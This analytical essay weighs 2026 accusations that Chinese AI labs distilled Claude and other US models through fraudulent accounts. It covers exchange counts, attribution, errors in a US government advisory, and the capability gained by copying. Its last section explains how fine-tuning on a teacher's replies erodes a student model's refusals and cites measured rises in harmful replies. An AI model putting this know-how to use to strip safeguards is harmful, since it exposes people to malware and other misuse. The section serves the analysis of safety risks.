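Anthropic is the only lab to have published exchange counts for named companies over several months. In February 2026 it accused three developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a letter dated 10 June, it told two senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba, the e-commerce and technology company that develops the Qwen models, had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). By September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese companies.

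| Developer | Published February 2026 | Published June 2026 | Published September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 28.8 million (22 April to 5 June) | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | – | 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | no count |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | – | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu | – | – | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
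| Xiaomi | – | – | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| SenseTime | – | – | no count |

These figures are all minimums, and they cover different lengths of time. Alibaba's two figures can't be added together, because the periods overlap for about five weeks. DeepSeek's figure rose the most. In July its accounts averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than five times the total Anthropic reported for it in February. DeepSeek may have copied much more by then, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting the copying.

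These counts may also include exchanges that were not used as training examples. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, and says Zhipu used most of them to clean up material it had already collected. Zhipu and Alibaba also used Claude to help develop the systems in which they trained their models. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' questions to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. All these uses broke Anthropic's rules, but they would add different amounts to a student model's training data.

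Some outsiders who share Anthropic's concerns are careful with these numbers. One is the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank that wants the United States to keep its lead in AI. Its paper *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* describes the February and June counts as allegations by Anthropic that nobody has independently verified. The paper's headline total of 44.8 million exchanges is the sum of Anthropic's two announcements.

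Other labs have published less. According to Lawfare, Google cited an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, less than 1% of the number Anthropic attributed to MiniMax alone.

### How Anthropic identified the companies

Anthropic bars Chinese companies, so the account names were little help in identifying the users. Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence by comparing internet addresses, the technical details attached to requests, and the infrastructure the accounts shared. In some cases, other companies had seen the same users on their own platforms.

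Anthropic reported its closest links to individuals for DeepSeek and Moonshot. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers at the lab, and that details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Some of these requests were for Claude to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders in ways that would satisfy Chinese censors. Few customers outside China would have a use for thousands of such answers, which supports the attribution.

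In the MiniMax case, Anthropic compared the timing of the requests with MiniMax's public product plans. It says it caught the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that when Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The quick switch shows that MiniMax followed Anthropic's releases closely, but many ordinary customers also switch to a better model on its first day.

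Volume and repetition, which Anthropic calls hallmarks of an attack, are ambiguous because a company testing Claude on a benchmark also sends thousands of similar questions. Testing is a less plausible explanation for requests to write out the reasoning behind an answer the user already has, because a tester wants to know whether Claude's answer is right.

The resellers make it harder to attribute requests to a company. One network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic also found that some of the accounts it linked to Alibaba had carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an account's owner does not reliably show who sent a given request. Anthropic has not explained how it divided the traffic of shared accounts among companies, and its totals depend on how it did so.

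The Alibaba figures from June show why the labs rely on links between accounts. If Alibaba had spread 28.8 million exchanges evenly over 25,000 accounts and 45 days, each account would have sent about 26 a day, less than a busy programmer might send, and no single account would have looked suspicious. The pattern was much more conspicuous by the campaign's peak. Anthropic reported in September that more than 3,500 accounts were then sending nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or more than 800 each.

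Anthropic's September disclosures contain better evidence that the companies trained on Claude's replies. SenseTime, an AI company based in Hong Kong, bought saved conversations with Claude from data vendors. Anthropic says SenseTime then used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs. Anthropic could therefore see part of the work that would normally stay hidden on the rival's computers. Anthropic also says Alibaba trained Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 on Claude's replies, though it doesn't explain how it knows that the data reached all three models.

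Anthropic says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests in one ten-day period, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. One user, whom Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. Another was an engineer at a large state-owned company, whose requests included working passwords and keys. Customers who kept the replies could check part of this account by comparing them with Anthropic's records, but Anthropic has not publicly named any of these users, and the ones it describes are unlikely to come forward.

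### Did Moonshot copy Claude Fable 5?

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. It is an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot said it outperformed every rival except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Quartz, 2026). On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot on X of covertly distilling American models, including Fable 5, on a large scale.

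A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied sarcastically the next day that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that several AI experts also objected, calling the accusations "political" and "reckless". They said officials had offered no justification and pointed out that copyright does not protect a model's outputs. The first objection is fair, but the second concerns whether copying would be theft, not whether Moonshot copied.

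Xian's dates leave out an earlier period of access. Anthropic disabled Fable worldwide after the US Commerce Department restricted it on 12 June, as Freifeld reported, so some people must have been using it before then. The 1 July date probably marks its return. Moonshot also wouldn't have needed to train all of K3 on Fable's outputs. It could have trained the underlying model over several months and then fine-tuned it on Fable's replies in the last few weeks. Two weeks might be enough for that fine-tuning.

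Still, the public evidence for the accusation is thin. Three US agencies repeated it in September, stating that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. In its September report, Anthropic attributes 23 million exchanges to Moonshot but says most of the relayed requests went to Claude Opus, an older and less capable line of models. The only distillation case it mentions involving Fable or the related Mythos models is Zhipu's, and Zhipu gave up on Fable because the safeguards spoiled its attempts to copy hacking skills.

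The agencies could have had other sources, such as a reseller or an informant, and Anthropic might not have published everything it knew. But Anthropic did not claim in its report that Moonshot had copied its best public model, even though it was well placed to know and had more reason than anyone to announce such copying.

OpenAI added its own accusation on 30 September, saying it had disrupted a coordinated campaign to extract the hidden reasoning of its models. It tied a core group of the accounts to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson reported that the company offered no hard evidence for that link. OpenAI says the operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking its encryption or reaching users' stored conversations. It first observed the activity in the first week of July. If the campaign began then, it could have contributed little to K3, which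 Moonshot released about a week later, though it might have helped a later model.

### The advisory's dates

The US government had been accusing Chinese developers of copying American models since spring. In an April memo, Kratsios described campaigns using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. The State Department then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

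The most detailed official accusation came on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China) of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) over millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies also recommend defences, mainly better detection and information sharing.

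The entry on DeepSeek contains a claim that outsiders can test. The agencies state that "between late 2024 and mid-2025" DeepSeek distilled twelve American models to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek had released both by 20 January 2025, and most of the twelve did not exist then:

| Model | Released |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 26 December 2024 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 | 24 February 2025 |
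| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 |
| *DeepSeek's update of R1* | *28 May 2025* |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 |
| *DeepSeek V3.2* | *1 December 2025* |

At most three of the twelve were available when R1 came out: GPT-4, GPT-4o and a smaller GPT-4 model. Sonnet 4.5 appeared at the end of September, which is later than mid-2025. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 also came too late for the May update of R1, after which DeepSeek moved its reasoning mode into the V3 series.

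A more charitable reading is that the agencies used "V3" for the whole series. DeepSeek could have used replies from both GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 for V3.2, released that December. If so, DeepSeek may well have copied the models on the list, but the agencies got the period wrong and were wrong to include R1. They may have combined several years of records under the names of DeepSeek's two best-known models.

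Other entries are careless too. The agencies say that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro three weeks after MiniMax released M2, so the data could only have helped a later version. For Moonshot, they list "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana" as separate models, although the second is a nickname for the first. They also list gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone may distil.

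The mistakes matter most for the agencies' claim about cost. DeepSeek estimated that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million, and said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The agencies call the estimate misleading because it omits the cost of data obtained by distillation. That could be true, but DeepSeek published the estimate in December 2024, before any of the Claude, Gemini or Grok models on the list existed. Only the older GPT-4 models could have supplied such data, so OpenAI's claims about late 2024 are better evidence than the agencies' list.

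The errors make it unwise to trust the advisory on any detail that has no other source, such as the claim about Fable and K3. They don't cast doubt on the exchange counts that Anthropic published separately, or show that DeepSeek avoided GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5. The advisory's entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list models and skills but not how the agencies traced the requests, so readers can't tell which claims come from intelligence and which repeat what the labs told the government.

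The agencies also infer from the scale and sophistication of the distillation that it is the "critical core" of the six companies' development. But the number of requests a company sends doesn't show how much of its model's ability came from the replies, because that depends on what else went into the training.

### What the accused companies and Beijing have answered

DeepSeek has given the fullest reply, though it came before the 2026 accusations. It published a peer-reviewed paper on R1 in Nature in September 2025. In accompanying material, its researchers said that V3's initial training used ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that V3 might therefore have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly, but said they had not deliberately added text generated by those models to the last phase of that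 training. They also told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

This would explain why V3 called itself ChatGPT, and DeepSeek's researchers made this specific denial to experts in their field. But DeepSeek did not release the training data, so the referees could not check the denial. One of them, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, told Nature's news service that he couldn't be completely sure R1 had not been trained on OpenAI's examples. He thought other labs' attempts to reproduce R1 suggested that DeepSeek's method would have worked without those examples. The denial concerns OpenAI and R1, so it doesn't answer Anthropic's 2026 claims about Claude.

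The other companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to Anthropic's February accusations when TechInformed reported on them. Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment on the June letter. Moonshot did not reply to CyberScoop in July. Xian posted only about the timing of Fable and K3, and did not deny that Moonshot had used older Claude models, as Anthropic had alleged in February. Silence is weak evidence of guilt, since lawyers often advise companies to say nothing, especially when a government is threatening sanctions. But it does mean nobody has publicly contested the account details and dates in Anthropic's reports.

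Beijing has rejected the accusations. The Chinese embassy called the White House's April claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry spoke of "unfounded accusations and smears" after the September advisory. The commerce ministry was more specific, saying that the claims lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The American labs agree with that description of distillation but object to its use without permission and through false accounts.

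### Admissions, reports and inferences

ByteDance has made the clearest admission so far, acknowledging in 2023 its early use of GPT-generated data, but neither Anthropic nor the agencies have accused ByteDance in these reports. DeepSeek's acknowledgement covers only answers picked up from web pages. Neither admission confirms any of the campaigns described in 2026.

The evidence for those campaigns is the word of Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government. Anthropic's claims are the most credible because it has published dates, numbers of accounts and descriptions of what the users asked for, and it would risk serious embarrassment if one of the companies could show that it had invented them. OpenAI's public case against DeepSeek has fewer details, and its case against Moonshot was weaker still at publication. An independent auditor could settle much of the doubt by examining a sample of the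 labs' records without publishing them.

The accusers' claims about motive are mostly inference. Anthropic says that MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax, and that the reseller offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic concludes from this that MiniMax wanted to harvest users' conversations for training. That is plausible, but MiniMax could also make money by reselling models that people in China cannot buy directly, and a reseller would naturally leave out Chinese models that its customers can get elsewhere.

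Anthropic is more cautious about Xiaomi, the phone maker, which offered free use of its MiMo-V2-Pro model and then extended the offer. Anthropic says Xiaomi may have done this to collect developers' conversations and replay them through Claude. The bulk copying began just as the free period was ending, which is consistent with such a plan, but Xiaomi may also have noticed only afterwards how useful the conversations were.

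The agencies' claim that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns is even harder to assess, because they do not say what it is based on. The rapid progress of Chinese models is not good evidence of copying either. SCSP points out that you cannot tell from benchmark scores alone how much of that progress is the developer's own and how much is due to distillation.

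## How much of a rival's capability comes from distillation?

The safety argument depends partly on how much Chinese developers gained from copying American models. If a rival would have reached the same capability within weeks anyway, the restrictions would delay it very little. Distillation probably saves followers some months and a lot of computing power, with the largest savings in skills that are new to them. But nobody has published a measurement for a frontier model, so this estimate is based on small experiments and indirect evidence.

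### What small datasets can teach

Early research suggested that copying was mostly superficial. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on replies from ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of these models' replies to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the models barely improved on tests of general knowledge, coding and arithmetic, even when the researchers increased the training text from 25 million tokens to 150 million. The models had learned ChatGPT's fluent, confident style but not its accuracy. Training them on several thousand examples of one type of factual question did improve their answers to that type, so copying could work for a narrow skill.

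Distillation looked more powerful once developers had reasoning traces and stronger student models. In January 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues at Stanford and other institutions published s1, a model they had fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples. Each example paired a question, usually mathematical, with a reasoning trace and answer from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The team selected the questions from a pool of 59,000. The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips and raised the student model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, from 8 of 30 problems to 15.

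DeepSeek ran a larger experiment of this kind when it released R1 the same month. It fine-tuned six smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning traces that R1 had helped generate. It also trained one small model by reinforcement learning alone, without a teacher. The table compares models built from 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

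| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning traces | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| 1,000 examples (s1) | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| 800,000 examples from DeepSeek | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| *R1 itself, a much larger model* | *79.8%* | *97.3%* | *71.5%* |

On AIME, 1,000 examples produced about half the gain that 800,000 did, although the teacher models were different. A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, so the student must have learned most of what it needed in pretraining, its initial training on general text. The examples probably taught it to work through a problem at length and check its steps. Scientific knowledge transferred less well, and the student trained on 800,000 examples still scored nine points below R1 on GPQA Diamond.

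The student model's size also limits what it can learn. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on the same 800,000 examples as the larger ones. The research group Epoch AI notes in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that it scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would give 25%.

The second row is the best evidence that distillation can give a developer a capability it would not soon have reached alone. The small model scored 47% on AIME after its own reinforcement learning, compared with 72.6% after distillation. But DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning without reasoning examples to its large V3 model, and the AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71%. The resulting model, R1-Zero, produced untidy text that mixed languages, but it shows that a developer with a strong enough model, as the companies Anthropic accuses have, can produce reasoning without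 a teacher's traces.

### What the data would cost

If we assume that each exchange produces 2,000 tokens of output and that the copier pays $15 per million tokens, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would amount to 300 million tokens and cost $4,500. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would amount to 26 billion tokens and cost $390,000.

The real figures could be much higher. In his Interconnects essay, Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, and DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged about 5,000 tokens each. Prices for the best models have also risen. Claude Fable 5 cost $10 to $50 per million tokens in June, according to LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* (2026), and labs normally charge the higher price for output.

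| Exchanges | Assumed tokens per exchange | Total tokens | Cost at $15 per million | Cost at $50 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 (DeepSeek, February) | 2,000 | 300 million | $4,500 | $15,000 |
| 13 million (MiniMax) | 2,000 | 26 billion | $390,000 | $1.3 million |
| 13 million (MiniMax) | 10,000 | 130 billion | $1.95 million | $6.5 million |
| 151 million (Alibaba, May to July) | 2,000 | 302 billion | $4.5 million | $15.1 million |
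| 151 million (Alibaba, May to July) | 10,000 | 1.5 trillion | $22.7 million | $75.5 million |

These sums leave out what labs charge for the text of the requests. But the copiers may have paid less than the list price, since American officials say they bought subscriptions in bulk (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). Most of the totals are small for companies that train frontier models.

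They are also small compared with the text used in pretraining. DeepSeek trained its V2 model on 8.1 trillion tokens, according to Epoch AI, so MiniMax's 26 billion would be about 0.3% of that. Even the highest estimate in the table is 4% of the roughly 36 trillion tokens Alibaba used to train Qwen3.

Fine-tuning needs much less text, though. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's set of 800,000 examples contained about 4 billion tokens. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives a figure of 6.4 billion. Lambert's team at the Allen Institute for AI used about 20 billion tokens to fine-tune its Olmo 3 model, and he thinks ten times as many would have been reasonable. MiniMax could therefore have filled an entire fine-tuning stage with Claude's replies, even at 2,000 tokens each.

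Lambert nevertheless dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible, even though s1 achieved its results with only 1,000. DeepSeek probably had less to gain from such traces because it had been building reasoning models for more than a year, while the model behind s1 had never learned to reason at length. Lambert also made his judgement before Anthropic reported a far higher count for DeepSeek in July, which is too large for a small experiment.

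### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI combines the results of dozens of benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare models tested on different benchmarks. The method estimates a capability c for each model and a difficulty d for each benchmark, and predicts the model's score as 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d))), where a reflects how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

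SCSP puts Kimi K3 at 158 on this index and Claude Fable 5 at 163. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, the five-point gap equals a little over four months of progress. K3 came out only five weeks after Fable 5, but it scored lower.

Other estimates of the lag are somewhat longer. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. That placed K3 between two OpenAI models released 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range from 4 to 14.

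The gap also depends on the skill. The Decoder's *Moonshots Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 beat every other tested model at building the visible parts of websites, but scored about 39% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, where some American models came close to 90%. Hacking is the skill that matters most to the safety argument. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports a comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

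The overall gap seems to have widened since the summer. In October, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro ranked fourth in the world on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, which then added harder tasks and more private test questions. On the revised index, K3.1 Pro scored 47 and came twelfth, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026). Part of the drop therefore comes from the change of test. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the lag at up to nine months.

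### Why catching up does not show copying

A narrowing gap could reflect successful copying by Chinese developers, but it could also reflect their own skill. Followers know which approaches have worked, and they can read published research, hire experienced people and train for well-known benchmarks. Their progress also depends on chips, some of which may have been obtained illegally. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) cites an American official's claim that DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwells. It argues for sanctions over distillation but concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much any campaign improved a model.

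The pattern of Chinese models' strengths doesn't show how much of their capability comes from distillation either. CNAS observes that they come closer to American models in software and science than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. This may be because software skills are easier to copy, or because developers with few chips put useful skills first. CNAS accepts that outsiders can't tell the two explanations apart.

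According to the essay *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, K3's preliminary overall index score lay exactly on the trend line for Chinese models. A large boost from distilling Fable 5 should have lifted K3 above that line. But if Chinese developers had been distilling all along, the trend would already include the benefits.

That autumn, American labs strengthened their defences against distillation, and Chinese developers released no flagship models for about two months. Many people took this as proof that the Chinese developers had depended on copying. Moonshot then released K3.1 Pro on 24 October. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, calls it the most direct counterexample to the idea that Chinese models rely entirely on distillation.

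Neither reading is well supported, because two months is an ordinary interval between flagship models and Moonshot could have trained K3.1 Pro on replies collected before the defences improved. If the gap keeps growing through 2027, it will be better evidence of dependence, but it could also grow because American developers are speeding up. 祁 reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably because Anthropic uses AI heavily in its own research. Export controls have tightened as well. An increase from four months to nine would reflect all of these changes, and nobody yet knows how much each would contribute.

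### Is distillation the "critical core"?

The three US agencies said that it was, judging by the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. CNAS argues similarly that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for these companies to invest so much in something that wasn't worthwhile. But the cost example weakens this argument, because a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model might spend another million on Claude's replies for only a small improvement.

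CNAS has some more direct evidence. It quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, as saying that Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts", and reports that a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm that distillation was widespread. It also notes that China has few firms like Scale AI, which pays experts to write training material for American labs, so Chinese developers may get such material from Claude instead. This suggests that distillation is common and useful, but not that it accounts for most of the models' capabilities.

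The main argument against the agencies concerns reinforcement learning, which now produces much of a leading model's skill. In this kind of training, a model has to learn from its own attempts, which the developer must generate on its own chips, so Claude's answers are no substitute. Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that copied data mostly helps a model get started. He thinks the harder problems are building varied training tasks and scoring attempts reliably, which a developer has to solve for itself. He doesn't think losing access to American models would slow Chinese labs much. Beren works at Zyphra, an American developer that also distils from other models, so he knows the technique but has some interest in defending it.

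Lambert reaches a similar conclusion in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. He says that copied examples are most useful when a model enters a new field, such as the research-level physics in the CritPt benchmark, where American models are far ahead. The developer still has much work left before its model performs like K3, and he thinks distillation contributes less to the final result as reinforcement learning grows. He also doubts that Fable 5 came out early enough to affect K3. *On Kimi K3*, by contrast, says that Fable 5 was probably the main source of the copied data, but it agrees that distillation explains far from all of K3's capability.

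A closed model can still help with reinforcement learning by grading the attempts of the model being trained. Lambert thinks the benefit is small, because such graders are unreliable and Fable 5 is too expensive to use at that scale. CNAS expects a larger benefit, because some tasks, such as translating a large program into another programming language, take a very capable model to grade. If models move on to longer tasks of this kind, access to Claude could become more valuable for grading even as its written answers become less valuable.

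Engineering also explains some of the progress. Brendan Burke, an analyst at Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese labs had achieved a roughly tenfold cut in the computing resources needed for attention, the calculation a model uses to relate each piece of text to the others. According to 佘, Moonshot credits K3's improvement to several original design changes. These claims are plausible, but they don't rule out distillation, because a developer can combine a new design with copied training data.

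Epoch AI has made the most useful estimate. It starts from rivals' shortage of computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Based on DeepSeek's distilled models, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's "mini" models, Epoch guesses that distillation can have the same effect as multiplying a company's computing power several times, but probably not by ten. It calls this evidence weak. As an illustration, if a company had a tenth of Anthropic's computing power and distillation multiplied its effect by four, the company could compete as if it had 40%, which would help it greatly but still leave it behind.

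"Critical core" therefore looks like an overstatement for developers that run their own reinforcement learning at scale. It may be more accurate for smaller companies. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent labs distill because they lack data, while labs inside large technology companies can use data from their parents' products. But the highest exchange count Anthropic has published is for Alibaba, which is one of those large companies.

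### What would they do without Claude?

The third premise depends on the difference between Chinese developers' present lag, roughly four to nine months, and the lag they would have if they had never copied a closed American model. Nobody can observe the second lag, which depends on what they would have used instead.

Chinese labs that lost access to Claude could hire experts to write training examples, as American labs do. Beren says China has plenty of suitable people and that labs prefer to copy because it is much cheaper and less trouble. The labs could also have their own models generate examples and keep the correct ones, but this would tie up scarce chips. Lambert describes distillation through an API as a way to get more computing power without buying hardware. Without Claude, the labs would therefore have to spend more money and use more of their chips, and the chips are harder to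 replace.

The easiest substitute is an open-weight teacher, such as DeepSeek's R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss. Rivals can also pay for access to a model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Artificial Analysis lists at $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of the top price for Fable 5. The teacher doesn't have to be the best model available. Lambert says the leading open projects for collecting reasoning examples have struggled to make use of the strongest models, and that a smaller model often teaches better.

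This substitution has two limits. An open model can't demonstrate a skill it lacks, so it is a poor replacement in fields where closed models are far ahead. Some open models may also have gained part of their ability by copying closed ones. CNAS warns that once one Chinese developer has absorbed skills from an American model, others can learn them from that developer's model without using Anthropic's. Cutting off access to Claude would then do little about skills that have already spread, but it could slow the spread of new ones.

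The share of a rival's capability that comes from distillation would also change if American labs slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese developers can do with their own talent, data and chips from what they derive from the United States, including by distillation. If the leading labs paused for safety reasons, Chinese developers would have less new American work to draw on, but the capability they build themselves would keep improving. People who hope for such a pause therefore have more reason to want to know how much distillation contributes.

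### An experiment that would isolate distillation

According to CNAS, the ideal test would be to train the same Chinese model twice under identical conditions, once with the copied data and once without it. Outsiders have neither the original model nor the data, and CNAS estimates that the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Only the accused companies could run the test exactly, and they have no reason to publish the result.

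Anthropic could run a smaller version of this experiment. It has already trained student models on Claude's reasoning traces to test its defences. If it kept the replies it says Alibaba collected, it could fine-tune one copy of an open Chinese model on them, a second copy on replies from an open-weight teacher, and a third on examples the model had generated itself. All three copies should then go through the same reinforcement learning, because the dispute is over how much of the head start remains afterwards. The comparison should also count the computing power used to generate examples, since that is part of what a copier saves.

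The gap between the first and second copies would show what Claude adds beyond a teacher model that anyone may use. Testing the copies on hacking as well as ordinary coding would show whether the gain extends to the skills that worry the labs. To estimate how many months Alibaba or Moonshot gained, researchers would still need those companies' training records to see how many of the replies they used.

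## Do copied models lose the original's safeguards?

A copied model always loses the filters and account monitoring of the company that made the original. Its refusals depend mostly on the copier, who can keep them, let them fade or train in new ones. Several Chinese models that American labs describe as copies have weak safeguards, and one of them is now very good at writing exploits (code that uses a software flaw to attack a program). But open models that nobody accuses of copying often have weak safeguards too, so distillation is probably not the main cause.

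### How ordinary answers wear away refusals

A student model won't learn to refuse from ordinary coding answers, and training on them may also make it lose refusals it learned earlier. This training changes the same parameters that produce refusals, and each coding example makes the student slightly more likely to begin its reply by helping. Training only measures how well the student predicts the teacher's coding answers, so nothing corrects the student if it also becomes more likely to write malware when asked. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting.

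A model chooses its words by scoring each option, and adding 3 to an option's score multiplies its odds by e³, or about 20. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses 95% of requests for malware, which is odds of 19 to 1. If training on the coding examples raises the score of helpful openings by 3 for every kind of request, those odds fall to about even, and the model refuses only 49% of requests for malware, even though none of the examples were about malware.

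Xiangyu Qi and colleagues measured how training on another model's answers weakens safeguards in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca examples, which another OpenAI model had written, and then gave each 330 harmful instructions. The share of replies in the most harmful category rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the fine-tuning badly weakened the models' refusals but did not eliminate them. The experiment resembles commercial copying fairly closely, since the examples were mostly everyday requests with another model's answers.

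A copier who wants to keep the refusals can add examples of them to the training data or repeat the safety training afterwards. Anthropic's warning that copies are unlikely to retain its safeguards therefore fairly describes what happens if the copier does neither.

Provider-side safeguards, such as filters, can't pass to the student because they aren't part of the teacher's replies. When a filter blocks something, the copier gets only an error or a short notice, which wouldn't teach the student how the filter decides what to block.

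A filter can still keep a dangerous skill out of a copied model, because blocked replies never reach the training data. Anthropic says its filter did this when Zhipu tried to copy hacking skills from Claude Fable 5, and that Zhipu gave up. But the protection has gaps. OpenAI found that training on full reasoning traces from programming and defensive security work can improve a copied model's hacking more than training on summaries does, 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表*.

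### Can a student learn to refuse?

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately tried to pass one model's refusals on to others. They sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and fine-tuned three small open models on its replies. They tested the fine-tuned models on 3,150 other harmful requests and used GPT-4o to judge the replies. The table shows how often each fine-tuned model gave an unsafe reply, compared with 3.1% for o1-mini.

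| Student | Before training | After all of o1-mini's replies | After simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

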